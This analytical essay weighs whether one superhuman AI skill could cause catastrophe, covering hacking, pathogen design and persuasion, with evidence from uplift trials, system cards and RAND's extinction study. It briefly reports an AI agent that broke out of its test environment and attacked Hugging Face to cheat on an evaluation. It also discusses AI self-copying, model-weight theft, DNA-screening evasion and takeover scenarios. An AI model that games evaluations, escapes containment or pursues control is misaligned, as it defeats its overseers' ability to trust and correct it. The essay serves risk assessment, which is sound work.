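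Cryptocurrency is also unusually easy to steal, because no central authority can cancel most transfers. Hackers who tried to take almost $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016 got away with $81 million, after other banks blocked or reversed the rest. An AI that stole from ordinary banks on a large scale would repeatedly have its transfers blocked or reversed.

Stolen money could lead to a catastrophe only through what the thief bought with it. Theft therefore falls under the bootstrapping reading, with all the same difficulties of managing people and avoiding notice.

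A stolen AI model might be more dangerous than stolen money, because the thief could remove its safeguards and run many copies. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study for the think tank RAND, lists 38 distinct ways to steal the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. According to the study, protecting that file against the most capable states would require substantial advances in security. A superhuman hacker could presumably steal models at least as well as those states.

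The value of the theft may not last, though. KBY Technologies reports an AISI finding that freely downloadable models trail the best ones by four to six months. If the gap stays that short, a thief gains only a few months' lead over people who wait. The thief also needs many computers to run the model. Secretly using other people's computers would take continuing work, because someone could notice the electricity bill or the slower service.

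An AI could also try to copy itself to computers outside its developer's control. Hacking is the skill it would need most for this. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 models from four leading AI companies got into real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. The agent that attacked Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation had also got out of its test environment. These incidents show that an AI can leave a test environment without any ambition to escape, but not that it could survive afterwards, when it would have to find computers to run on, keep access to them and avoid the people looking for it.

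### Attackers and defenders with the same tools

The argument so far unrealistically assumes that defenders have no comparable AI. PHP's developers could use AI to test their fixes, and software makers are using it to find flaws before attackers do. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

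Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argued that growing investment on both sides can favour attackers at first and defenders later. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a program has n flaws, and that attackers and defenders each have the same chance p of finding any given flaw. An attacker can use only the flaws that the defenders missed, so on average

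usable flaws = n × p × (1 − p)

For a program with 100 flaws, the results are:

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Average number of usable flaws | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

Better tools help attackers until each side finds half of the flaws, and after that they help defenders. But an attacker may need only one flaw, so defenders are not safe until they find almost all of them. The table also assumes that the two sides find flaws independently. If they use similar tools, they will tend to find the same ones, which favours whoever searches first. Software makers can search before they release a program, but not for old software already running in hospitals and power stations.

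The least realistic assumption is that defenders fix every flaw they find. Ferreira reports that a small group of PHP's maintainers had known about the bug for two years. Many organisations install fixes weeks late, and some industrial equipment is too old to receive them. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks this is why AI will help attackers more than defenders for now. Martin says Chismon started from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attack is a technical problem and defence is a political one. An attacker can use an AI against a target and accept some failures, but a hospital can't accept failures when an AI rewrites the software that runs its equipment.

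The expected rise in attacks has been slow to arrive. In September and again in November, Martin reported that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks. Horne still expected an "unprecedented rise" within months, and the NCSC's *Cyber chief* warned of AI-powered attacks on critical British infrastructure within two years. Euronews' *OpenAI models crack UK's toughest hacking test in five hours* (2026) reported that AI-assisted attacks had hit the European Commission, as well as other institutions, by 2 December. The delay could mean that defenders are keeping up, or that attackers do not yet have the best models.

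Motive also limits the damage. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want, but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. Most capable hackers want money or secrets. Criminals need victims who can still pay, and a state that shut down another country's power grid would risk retaliation. The damage they have done so far is therefore poor evidence about a group, or an AI, that wanted to kill as many people as possible. Such an attacker would have no reason to stop at a ransom demand, but to cause deaths on that scale it would still have to keep essential services off for months or mislead a nuclear-armed state.

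## Whether superhuman biological design would be enough

Biology is the strongest case for the single-skill claim because a contagious pathogen, once released, would spread from person to person without further effort by the attacker, whereas a hacker would have to keep breaking back in as engineers restored services. But most of the difficulty comes before the release, and a superhuman ability to design pathogens would remove only part of it.

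### What self-replication replaces

Carlsmith thinks an AI would need agency to persist when people resist it, but a contagious pathogen can persist without a plan. Travelers carry it to other countries, and it is hard to eliminate because it is soon in many places.

If each infected person infects R others on average, one case leads to this many new cases in the nth round of infection:

new cases = Rⁿ

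When R is 2, the 24th round contains about 17 million new cases. With five days between rounds, that takes four months. The formula holds only early in an outbreak, before people become immune or change their behaviour, and many outbreaks die out by chance while they are still small.

A disease wouldn't have to be exceptionally deadly to kill ten million people. If half of the world's eight billion people caught it, one death in every 400 infections would be enough. The World Health Organization estimated that the Covid-19 pandemic led to 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, far more than any cyberattack has caused.

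Replication only partly substitutes for agency, though, because a pathogen cannot plan for a quarantine. It may evolve in ways that help it survive one, but evolution favours the variants that spread best, which may not be the ones the attacker wanted. Nobody can control whom a pandemic infects, either, so it is a poor weapon for anyone who wants their own side to survive.

Replication also contributes nothing until someone has made and released a working pathogen. Transformer compares a narrow but dangerous model to a toddler with a gun, who "can still be deadly". The toddler's gun is already built and loaded, so the comparison fits a finished pathogen better than a design.

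### From a design to a release

| Stage | What it requires | What a superhuman designer would contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Predicting which pathogen would have the intended effects | Nearly everything |
| Making | A laboratory, materials and practical skill | Little |
| Testing | Experiments to find out whether the prediction was right | Fewer failures, but not the experiments |
| Release | The will to kill, and enough secrecy to get that far | Nothing |

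Superhuman biological design would therefore not be enough on its own. Whether it would be enough to help people cause a catastrophe depends on who they are. A state with its own laboratories might lack only the design, but a lone attacker would also lack almost everything else.

Some attackers might not need to design a pathogen, because nature has already produced dangerous ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 uses separate thresholds for known and new weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon.

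Superhuman design matters mainly for the second threshold. With a known pathogen, the more useful skill is coaching people through the laboratory work. Much of the public debate about AI and biological weapons is about coaching, and evidence about coaching can't settle what a superhuman designer could do.

### What design tools have produced

Biological design tools and chatbots help with different stages. The tools are mostly useful to specialists, who know what to do with a proposed sequence. A chatbot can explain a paper, suggest why an experiment failed and answer follow-up questions, but it is a general-purpose system.

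In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University published the first complete viral genomes written by AI. The viruses infect only bacteria. The AI models' developers had trained them on natural genomes, roughly as chatbots are trained on text, but had left out viruses that infect people, other animals or plants. The researchers tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. Some of these outcompeted the natural virus on which the work was based.

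No human expert could write a whole working genome unaided, so the models are arguably superhuman, at least at this task. But people chose the natural virus to imitate, picked the designs worth trying, built them and tested them. They also chose an unusually easy case. The virus has a tiny genome that scientists have studied for decades, and it is harmless to humans, so the researchers could test hundreds of variants quickly and safely. The experiment provides little evidence about whether a model could predict how a new virus would behave in the human body or spread through a population.

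General-purpose models are also becoming good at biological design. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 leads on most of the company's life-science benchmarks, including those for protein design. If the best systems for biological design are general-purpose models, they will also be able to plan and coach. A system that excels only at biological design may then never matter much in practice.

### Chatbots against virologists

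Since 2025, chatbots have beaten experts at answering questions about laboratory problems. The best-known comparison is the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions, many with images. Thirty-six virologists answered questions from their own specialties, with internet access, and averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and, according to METR (2026), outperformed 94% of the experts. In September 2026, Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on an updated version, more than two and a half times the experts' average.

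Chatbots can also give novices some of this ability. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had access to several leading models with novices who had no AI, on tasks done entirely on a computer. The novices with AI did better on seven of the eight benchmarks, and they beat experts on three of the four that had expert scores. But they often did worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they were not making full use of it.

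Both tests leave out the laboratory. Someone can know why an experiment usually fails and still be unable to carry it out.

### Novices in a real laboratory

The largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work took place between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received no teaching apart from safety training and a lesson in using AI.

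The participants used a harmless virus to work on five tasks that together resembled producing a virus from genetic material. The main question was how many would complete the three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they came out, and reported the predictions in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The superforecasters in this group had a record of accurate forecasts on other subjects.

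| Completed all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of the whole sample | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but with only nine successes in all, the trial could have missed a moderate effect. Other measures give some evidence of one. In the AI group, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74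 to 2.62. A fivefold improvement from mid-2025 models is therefore very unlikely. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

After reading the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the AI, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, disagreed with what the trial had first seemed to show, that beginners lack practical skill and no chatbot can supply it. In one task, participants had to choose the right materials from a list, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 AI users who got that far as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them finished the task, so the difficulty appeared to be in the lab work.

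According to the notebooks, many participants had requested several candidates and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 used the wrong materials and another four used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 (41%) did. The models had often given bad advice.

If all 60 had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose well may also have been better at the practical work. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. The trial is good evidence about mid-2025 models, but newer ones may help a beginner considerably more.

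### The newest models

Companies test their models on biology before release, and in 2026 the results came close to some of the companies' danger thresholds. In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of its CB-2 threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In a separate post about safeguards, Anthropic said that Fable 5, the generally available version of the same model, outperformed experts on some highly complex biological tasks.

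Mythos 5.1 followed in September, and Anthropic again concluded that it was below CB-2. Specialists in biology and biosecurity worked with the model on catastrophic scenarios and rated its help on a scale from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. A 4 means the model offers rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert, and no expert has yet given any model that score.

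The model did better in a defensive exercise. Five biologists with doctorates, each supported by experts in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Only two of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Graders could not reliably tell which plans came from these specialists, and the best plan by a non-specialist scored higher than one of the specialists' plans on every measure. The model therefore replaced a good deal of expertise in planning, but nobody tried to carry out the plans.

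The model seldom produced new ideas and tended to converge on the same design however people prompted it. Its plans were optimistic at first and included the practical obstacles only after people challenged them. Reviewers found errors in scale of a factor of ten or more, and figures that turned out to be guesses. Beginners, who most needed the help, noticed such errors less often than experts did.

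Mythos 5.2, released in November, had similar faults. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its system card's description of an exercise about viruses that infect bacteria. Of the 16 participants, 13 said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. Yet no report in the series of exercises has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how novel its ideas were. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model was below CB-2, but doubted that these tests would reveal in advance when a model crossed that threshold. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, noted that such judgments depend heavily on exercises that take a lot of human labour.

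SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) similarly describes OpenAI's newest model as highly capable in biology, with mixed changes from earlier versions and no distinct jump. An early variant with its outer filters switched off rarely refused requests related to evading the checks on DNA orders. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused all of them.

As of December 2026, general-purpose models score higher than most virologists on written virology tests. They are not superhuman at designing pathogens, because they are weakest at the originality and judgment that a new design would require.

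### Obstacles between a design and a weapon

The most familiar objection concerns tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people acquire through practice and find hard to write down. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that some of these skills are much harder to learn than others. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose an undocumented failure. They think the simplest ways of misusing biology require only the basic skills, which many people already have. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022.

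The trial by Hong and colleagues partly supports them. More than half of the beginners learned to grow cells, but only about one in 17 completed all three core tasks. Each skill may be easy enough to learn while the whole sequence remains hard, as the multiplication argument implies. An AI coach might improve the odds at several steps, but coaching is a different skill from design. The coach must work out what a confused person has done wrong from an incomplete description, and someone must still be willing to spend months in a laboratory.

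A second obstacle is that only experiments can show whether a design works. About 19 in 20 of the AI-written genomes failed, even though the virus was simple and experts had selected the most promising designs. An attacker would face a worse problem, because nobody can measure how a disease spreads among people without exposing people to it, and data from animals or cells might mislead. A superhuman designer would have fewer failures, and a perfect one would have none, but it would still need to know what happens in human bodies and crowds, and that information also comes mainly from experiments.

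Robots could eventually replace much of the manual work in a laboratory. In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed tens of thousands of experiments for Ginkgo's robots to carry out and had reduced the cost of a method for making proteins by 40%. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory test of how much of a simulated laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out by itself, using harmless organisms. But an AI that runs a laboratory needs skills beyond design, because it has to plan experiments, interpret messy results and decide what to try next. Somebody also has to own the robots, and a company that rents them out can ask customers what they are making.

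The history of biological weapons is also somewhat reassuring. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with plenty of money and some scientifically trained members, tried to make them in the early 1990s, but its attempts apparently killed nobody. The cult turned to nerve gas and killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The Soviet programme that Sotala cites did produce weapons in enormous quantities, but it employed tens of thousands of people. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley blamed the failures of several programmes on missing knowledge, but also on bad management and secrecy, which stopped experts from learning from one another.

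None of those groups had an AI adviser, so their failures can't show what a similar group would achieve now. There have also been too few programmes for a precise estimate. But the record suggests that help with running the work would matter most, since a better design would not have fixed a badly run laboratory. An AI that could manage a small team, or replace it, might have fixed that problem, but it would need more than skill at design.

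CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked researchers who had used its models in ways that could support weapons development. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five such cases. Trained scientists are more likely than beginners to have what the later stages of weapons development require. But research that could support a weapon often has peaceful uses, and these cases do not show that anyone was trying to build one.

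The last common objection is that attackers would have to buy synthetic DNA, and many suppliers check the order and the customer. AI could weaken the check on orders. In October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign proteins of concern in ways that some screening software missed. They told the suppliers before publishing, and the updated software caught about 97% of the designs judged most likely to work. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could design DNA that would pass screening and still function. The model met all the criteria for one of ten targets, but Anthropic doubts that success on the test means a design would work in reality.

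Screening is the only obstacle that design skill itself might help overcome, since a designer that understood what the software looked for might avoid it. That skill would not help with the check on the customer, which an attacker could pass only by deceiving people or by having a legitimate reason to order. Gounder also points to gaps in DNA screening and in the American rules for risky research, which an attacker could benefit from without needing an AI to create them.

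### How much AI adds to the yearly risk

Nobody can measure the chance of an event that has never happened, so researchers have asked experts to estimate it. The largest such study, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with good forecasting records, about the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The table gives the specialists' median answers, from *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, and two later sets of estimates.

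| Who or what made the estimate | Assumption | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 46 specialists | Baseline | 0.3% |
| 46 specialists | AI gains certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| Parry and colleagues' forecasters | Before seeing the trial of novices | 0.3% |
| Parry and colleagues' forecasters | After seeing it | 0.2% |
| Parry and colleagues' forecasters | A later trial finds 25% succeeding with AI and 5% without | 0.7% |
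| *Dual Use AI Capabilities* (lone attackers only) | Baseline | 0.15% |
| *Dual Use AI Capabilities* (lone attackers only) | AI helps many more science graduates make a fairly complex virus and plan an attack | 1.0% |

A constant yearly risk of 0.3% would amount to about 3% over a decade, and a yearly risk of 1.5% would amount to about 14%.

An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is a hundredth the size of a catastrophe as defined here, so the chance of ten million deaths must be lower than these figures, and perhaps much lower. Parry and colleagues also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, and they included accidents as well as attacks, so part of the baseline doesn't involve any intent to kill.

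It is possible to work backwards from one estimate to the size of epidemic it assumes. According to *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, the rise from 0.15% to 1.0% would mean 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Since the risk rises by 0.85 percentage points,

average deaths per epidemic = 12,000 ÷ 0.0085 ≈ 1.4 million

That average is well below ten million, though it could include a small chance of something far worse. The estimate assumes that AI raises the share of science graduates who can make such a virus by 10 percentage points. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the share of beginners who finished the core tasks did not rise, but the trial was too small to rule out an increase of about that size. According to the report, the damage would be greater if AI also helped people discover new viruses. Only that scenario involves design, so most of these forecasts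 are about coaching.

Forecasters also disagree widely. The middle half of the first answers that Parry and colleagues collected ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range, so the median does not represent a consensus.

The specialists put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists. Most of them did not expect this until after 2030, but tests found that o3 had done so in 2025. Taken literally, their answers implied that the risk was already close to 1.5%. Yet when Parry and colleagues surveyed a partly similar group later that year, the median estimate was still 0.3%. The two groups may have differed, or success on a written test may have seemed more alarming as a hypothetical than it did after it happened.

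The trial of novices had a small effect in the other direction. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. They expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed if the trial were repeated with 2026 models. That forecast may be too low, because they made it before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how many of the failures came from mistakes that newer models avoid.

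Precautions affect the risk about as much as AI does in these forecasts. According to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, the specialists thought that screening DNA orders and safeguarding AI models would bring the risk almost back to baseline. That assumes governments adopt these measures and the measures work. Safeguards on a capable model offer little protection once anyone can download it.

### Vaccines, detection and protective equipment

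Even after a successful release, the number of deaths depends heavily on the response, most of which the attacker's designer cannot control.

Vaccines are the best-known defence, but they take time to develop. In January 2020, scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine in early December. By then, countries had reported about 1.5 million deaths. Researchers at Imperial College London later estimated that Covid-19 vaccines prevented at least 14 million deaths in their first year of use. A coalition of governments and foundations now aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat.

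A hundred days is still a long time if nothing slows the disease. If cases double every five days, as in the earlier example, one case would lead to about a million new ones in the 20th round, on day 100. Manufacturing and distributing billions of doses would take even longer. AI could speed up vaccine design, but the need for human trials and manufacturing would still limit defenders, much as the need for experiments limits an attacker.

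Earlier detection gives every other measure more time. At the same rate of growth, an outbreak found 30 days sooner is 64 times smaller. Some programmes look for unfamiliar genetic material in waste water or in samples from travellers, which can reveal a pathogen that doctors do not yet know to test for. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina says AI is changing how health agencies build such systems. But a warning helps only if officials believe and act on it, and in early 2020 many governments were weeks late in acting.

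Protective equipment is less dependent on knowing what the pathogen is. A vaccine has to match a particular disease, so an attacker's design could affect whether existing vaccines work. A respirator that filters out at least 95% of airborne particles does so whatever the particles contain. An outbreak shrinks once precautions prevent a large enough share of infections, c, to satisfy

R × (1 − c) < 1

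To make an outbreak shrink, people have to prevent more than half of infections if R is 2 and more than three quarters if R is 4. Good respirators, cleaner indoor air and less contact could together achieve that for an airborne disease, but only if enough people kept up these precautions. People take respirators off to eat and sleep, and many refuse to wear them. In 2020, hospitals in rich countries ran short of respirators even though manufacturers already knew how to make them.

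Stockpiling reusable respirators for the workers who supply food, water, electricity and medical care would cost much less than equipping everyone. It would not stop a pandemic, but it could prevent the additional deaths that would follow if those workers fell ill or stayed at home. Most countries have not built such stockpiles. Governments could do so now without knowing how a pathogen would be designed, so the death toll from a well-designed one would depend partly on whether they do.

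## How large a catastrophe one skill could cause

People who disagree about whether one skill would be enough for catastrophe sometimes have very different amounts of harm in mind. An engineered epidemic that killed 50,000 people would be the deadliest terrorist attack in history. Ten million deaths would be 200 times as many, and humanity would still control its own future after the smaller epidemic.

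| Threshold | Least harm that meets it |
|---|---|
| "Catastrophic risk" in California law | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage or loss, in one incident |
| OpenAI's "severe harm" | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
| Catastrophe | Ten million deaths |
| Permanent loss of human control | No minimum number of deaths |
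| Extinction | About 8.2 billion deaths |

California's figures come from SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025. OpenAI's come from its policy on dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic" for existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems, but gives no number. For new biological weapons, though, Anthropic has in mind events at least as bad as Covid-19.

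One skill could plausibly be enough to reach the two lowest thresholds if people supplied the motive. Human hackers did about $10 billion of damage with NotPetya, and Lloyd's modelled an attack on a payments system that would cost trillions.

The thresholds involve different kinds of harm, however, so a higher death toll doesn't always require more abilities. Covid-19 killed more than ten million people, but humanity kept control of its future. A persuasive AI could in theory take that control without killing anyone.

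### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

The think tank RAND examined the highest threshold, human extinction, in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025). Michael Vermeer, who led the project, described its method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans*. He, an engineer and a mathematician hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to refute this by constructing one. They asked only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

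The team examined three scenarios:

- *Nuclear war:* Nine countries have more than 12,000 warheads between them. Exploding them all would be cataclysmic, but people are too numerous and dispersed for the explosions to reach everyone. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. The team found no plausible route to extinction.
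- *Pathogens:* The team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably be nearly 100% lethal and that an AI could spread it quickly around the world. But some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them too. The team could not say whether extinction was likely in this scenario, but could not rule it out.
- *Geoengineering:* Some industrial gases warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does and persist for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons, less than the mass of plastic people produce each year, could make the Earth uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the report as calling this "a true extinction threat", though the team was unsure what AI would contribute to it.

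Vermeer concluded that extinction would be extremely hard to cause but could not be ruled out. The geoengineering scenario undermines his team's original idea that humans are too adaptable and dispersed to be wiped out. But it is weaker evidence of a danger from AI, because the destructive part is ordinary chemical manufacturing.

The pathogen scenario shows how much harder extinction is than mass death. If a disease killed 99.99% of people, one in 10,000 would survive:

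8.2 billion × 0.0001 = 820,000 survivors

Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. To leave only 8,200, the disease would have to kill 99.9999% of everyone alive, and greater lethality would not be enough to achieve that, because

survivors = population × (1 − share infected × share of the infected who die)

If a disease killed everyone who caught it, but 1% of the world's population never caught it, 82 million people would survive. A superhuman designer might make a pathogen deadlier, but to kill everyone, somebody would still have to get it to every remote island, ship and research station.

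A total of 820,000 survivors is less reassuring if they are scattered. A city of a million would have about 100 of them, and few would know how to farm. Communities that had isolated themselves would have much better prospects, since their members would still be together.

### Four requirements at once

Vermeer's team identified four things an AI would need in order to cause extinction and concluded that it would fail if it lacked any of them. This table compares them with what each of the three skills could supply directly.

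| Requirement | Persuasion | Hacking | Biological design |
|---|---|---|---|
| The objective of causing extinction | No | No | No |
| Control of key physical systems | Only through people | Partly | No |
| The ability to persuade people to help and to avoid detection | Yes | Partly | No |
| The ability to keep going without people | No | No | No |

If all four are necessary, no single skill is sufficient, however good an AI is at it. Biological design, the strongest candidate at the scale of ten million deaths, could provide the weapon but none of the four, which are all things needed besides the weapon.

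An AI could be superhuman at all three skills and still have no reason to kill anyone, because an objective isn't a skill. A person could give it the objective, as in the assisted reading. But people cannot supply the last requirement indefinitely, because anyone who maintained the AI's computers would be among those it had to kill.

The team may have overstated how often an AI would need all four requirements. The Sociable's summary gives only three for the geoengineering scenario: organising large-scale manufacturing, hiding it, and intending extinction. It omits surviving without people, presumably because the gases would keep warming the planet after the AI had stopped working. Even so, manufacturing on that scale while hiding it from international monitoring would take far more than one skill.

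The list is weaker evidence against the bootstrapping reading, since an AI might persuade people to give it control of machines and to build robots that could maintain it. Hacking could also provide more of the things on the list in future. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND warns that a single software update might be enough to make millions of robots serve a hostile AI. A hacker who took over those robots could act in the physical world without building anything, but would still need to be able to run mines, factories and power stations with them.

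### Replies to RAND

The main published reply is *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, by the Existential Risk Observatory. It objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to the three methods studied, and that Vermeer's team was trying to predict the plans of something vastly more intelligent than they were.

This is a fair objection to treating three scenarios as a complete list, although one commenter complained that the reply offers no concrete alternative. But the objection gives little support to the single-skill claim, because it applies to a superintelligence with many superhuman skills. An AI that is ordinary at everything except hacking has no general advantage in inventing ways to kill people.

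The Observatory's main argument is that an AI could take control without killing nearly everyone, and could then cause extinction by any method it liked, over any length of time. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people. The Netherlands, with nine million inhabitants, then surrendered:

1,150 ÷ 9,000,000 ≈ 0.013%

The same share of today's world population would be about one million people, a tenth of the number for a catastrophe.

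One commenter replied that this unfairly changes the question, because RAND had deliberately studied only methods that could kill everyone. The Observatory answered that control makes killing everyone easier, since a ruler can order one part of the population to kill another. That is a good answer if the question is whether AI could ever lead to extinction. RAND asked a narrower question, which excluded most of the ways people expect AI to become that dangerous.

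But the Rotterdam figure is a poor guide to how many deaths a takeover requires. The German air raids on Britain in 1940 and 1941 killed more than 40,000 civilians, about seven times the Rotterdam share of the population, and Britain did not surrender. Covid-19 killed about fifteen times the Rotterdam share of the world's population, but there was no enemy to surrender to. The Dutch faced an army that was already in their country and could occupy it. An AI would need a comparable force, such as robots or human followers, and the ability to issue demands and enforce them.

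A takeover might still be easier in one respect, because nobody outside could free humanity the way other countries eventually freed the Netherlands. But the AI would have that advantage only after taking control everywhere.

The Observatory suggests that an AI could get people to help it by manipulating their beliefs or by hiring them with money stolen from banks. Someone would still have to plan the operation and manage the people, which is the usual difficulty with bootstrapping arguments. The argument from loss of control is therefore a reason to think extinction is more achievable for a broadly capable AI than RAND's analysis implies, but a weaker reason to think one skill would be enough.

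### Collapse followed by another disaster

RAND's report concedes that extinction could follow a disaster that most people agree is survivable, because the much smaller population left after a collapse would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, notes that some past cataclysms might wipe out humans if they happened now.

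How much this adds depends on how long the survivors stay vulnerable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a natural disaster capable of killing them all occurs once in 100,000 years on average. The chance of one occurring before they recover is about 1% if recovery takes 1,000 years and about 18% if it takes 20,000. Survivors could also die out through war or disease, which are much more frequent. But for natural disasters alone to make extinction likely, the collapse would have to last a very long time.

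Disasters could also coincide. In the report's example, a pathogen would not need to remain more than 99% lethal if nuclear weapons destroyed the places where survivors had gathered. That would make each part easier, but someone would have to obtain and coordinate both weapons, which takes more abilities than either alone.

Whether a chain of disasters counts as the work of one skill depends on what keeps it going. One test is to imagine switching the AI off after its first act. An epidemic would keep spreading and might cause hospitals and food supplies to fail. It seems reasonable to attribute all the resulting deaths to the skill that made the epidemic possible, provided that the people involved would have failed to cause it without that skill. But a takeover would stop, because it requires somebody to keep exercising control. If the AI had to make a new plan at each stage, the outcome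 would depend on broad agency as well as the original skill.

An asteroid that struck the survivors thousands of years later would pass the test, since it would arrive whether or not the AI was running. But the skill would be only one of two causes. Chin makes a related distinction between first-order risks and second-order ones, which are unintended consequences of an earlier effect, such as political instability after mass unemployment. The more a catastrophe depends on such consequences, the less we can learn from it about the original skill, because almost any large shock might have started them.

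Humanity could also lose control to a person, such as the one who directs the planning zombie, but a human dictator would have to make his control last beyond his death.

### Which skills the companies track

AI companies set separate thresholds for different skills, which can make them look as if they endorse the claim that one superhuman skill would be enough for catastrophe. The table lists the abilities that the three leading American companies single out in their main safety frameworks.

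| Ability | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (July 2026) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Two thresholds | Two thresholds | Two thresholds, also covering radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Hacking | Two thresholds | None of its own | One threshold |
| Persuasion or manipulation | Removed | None of its own | One exploratory threshold |
| AI research | Two thresholds | One threshold | Two thresholds |

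OpenAI used to track persuasion as a risk, so it tested how persuasive o1's arguments were. It dropped the category in April 2025, when it began to require that a tracked risk be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria, but did not say which one it failed, and argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It instead relies on its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

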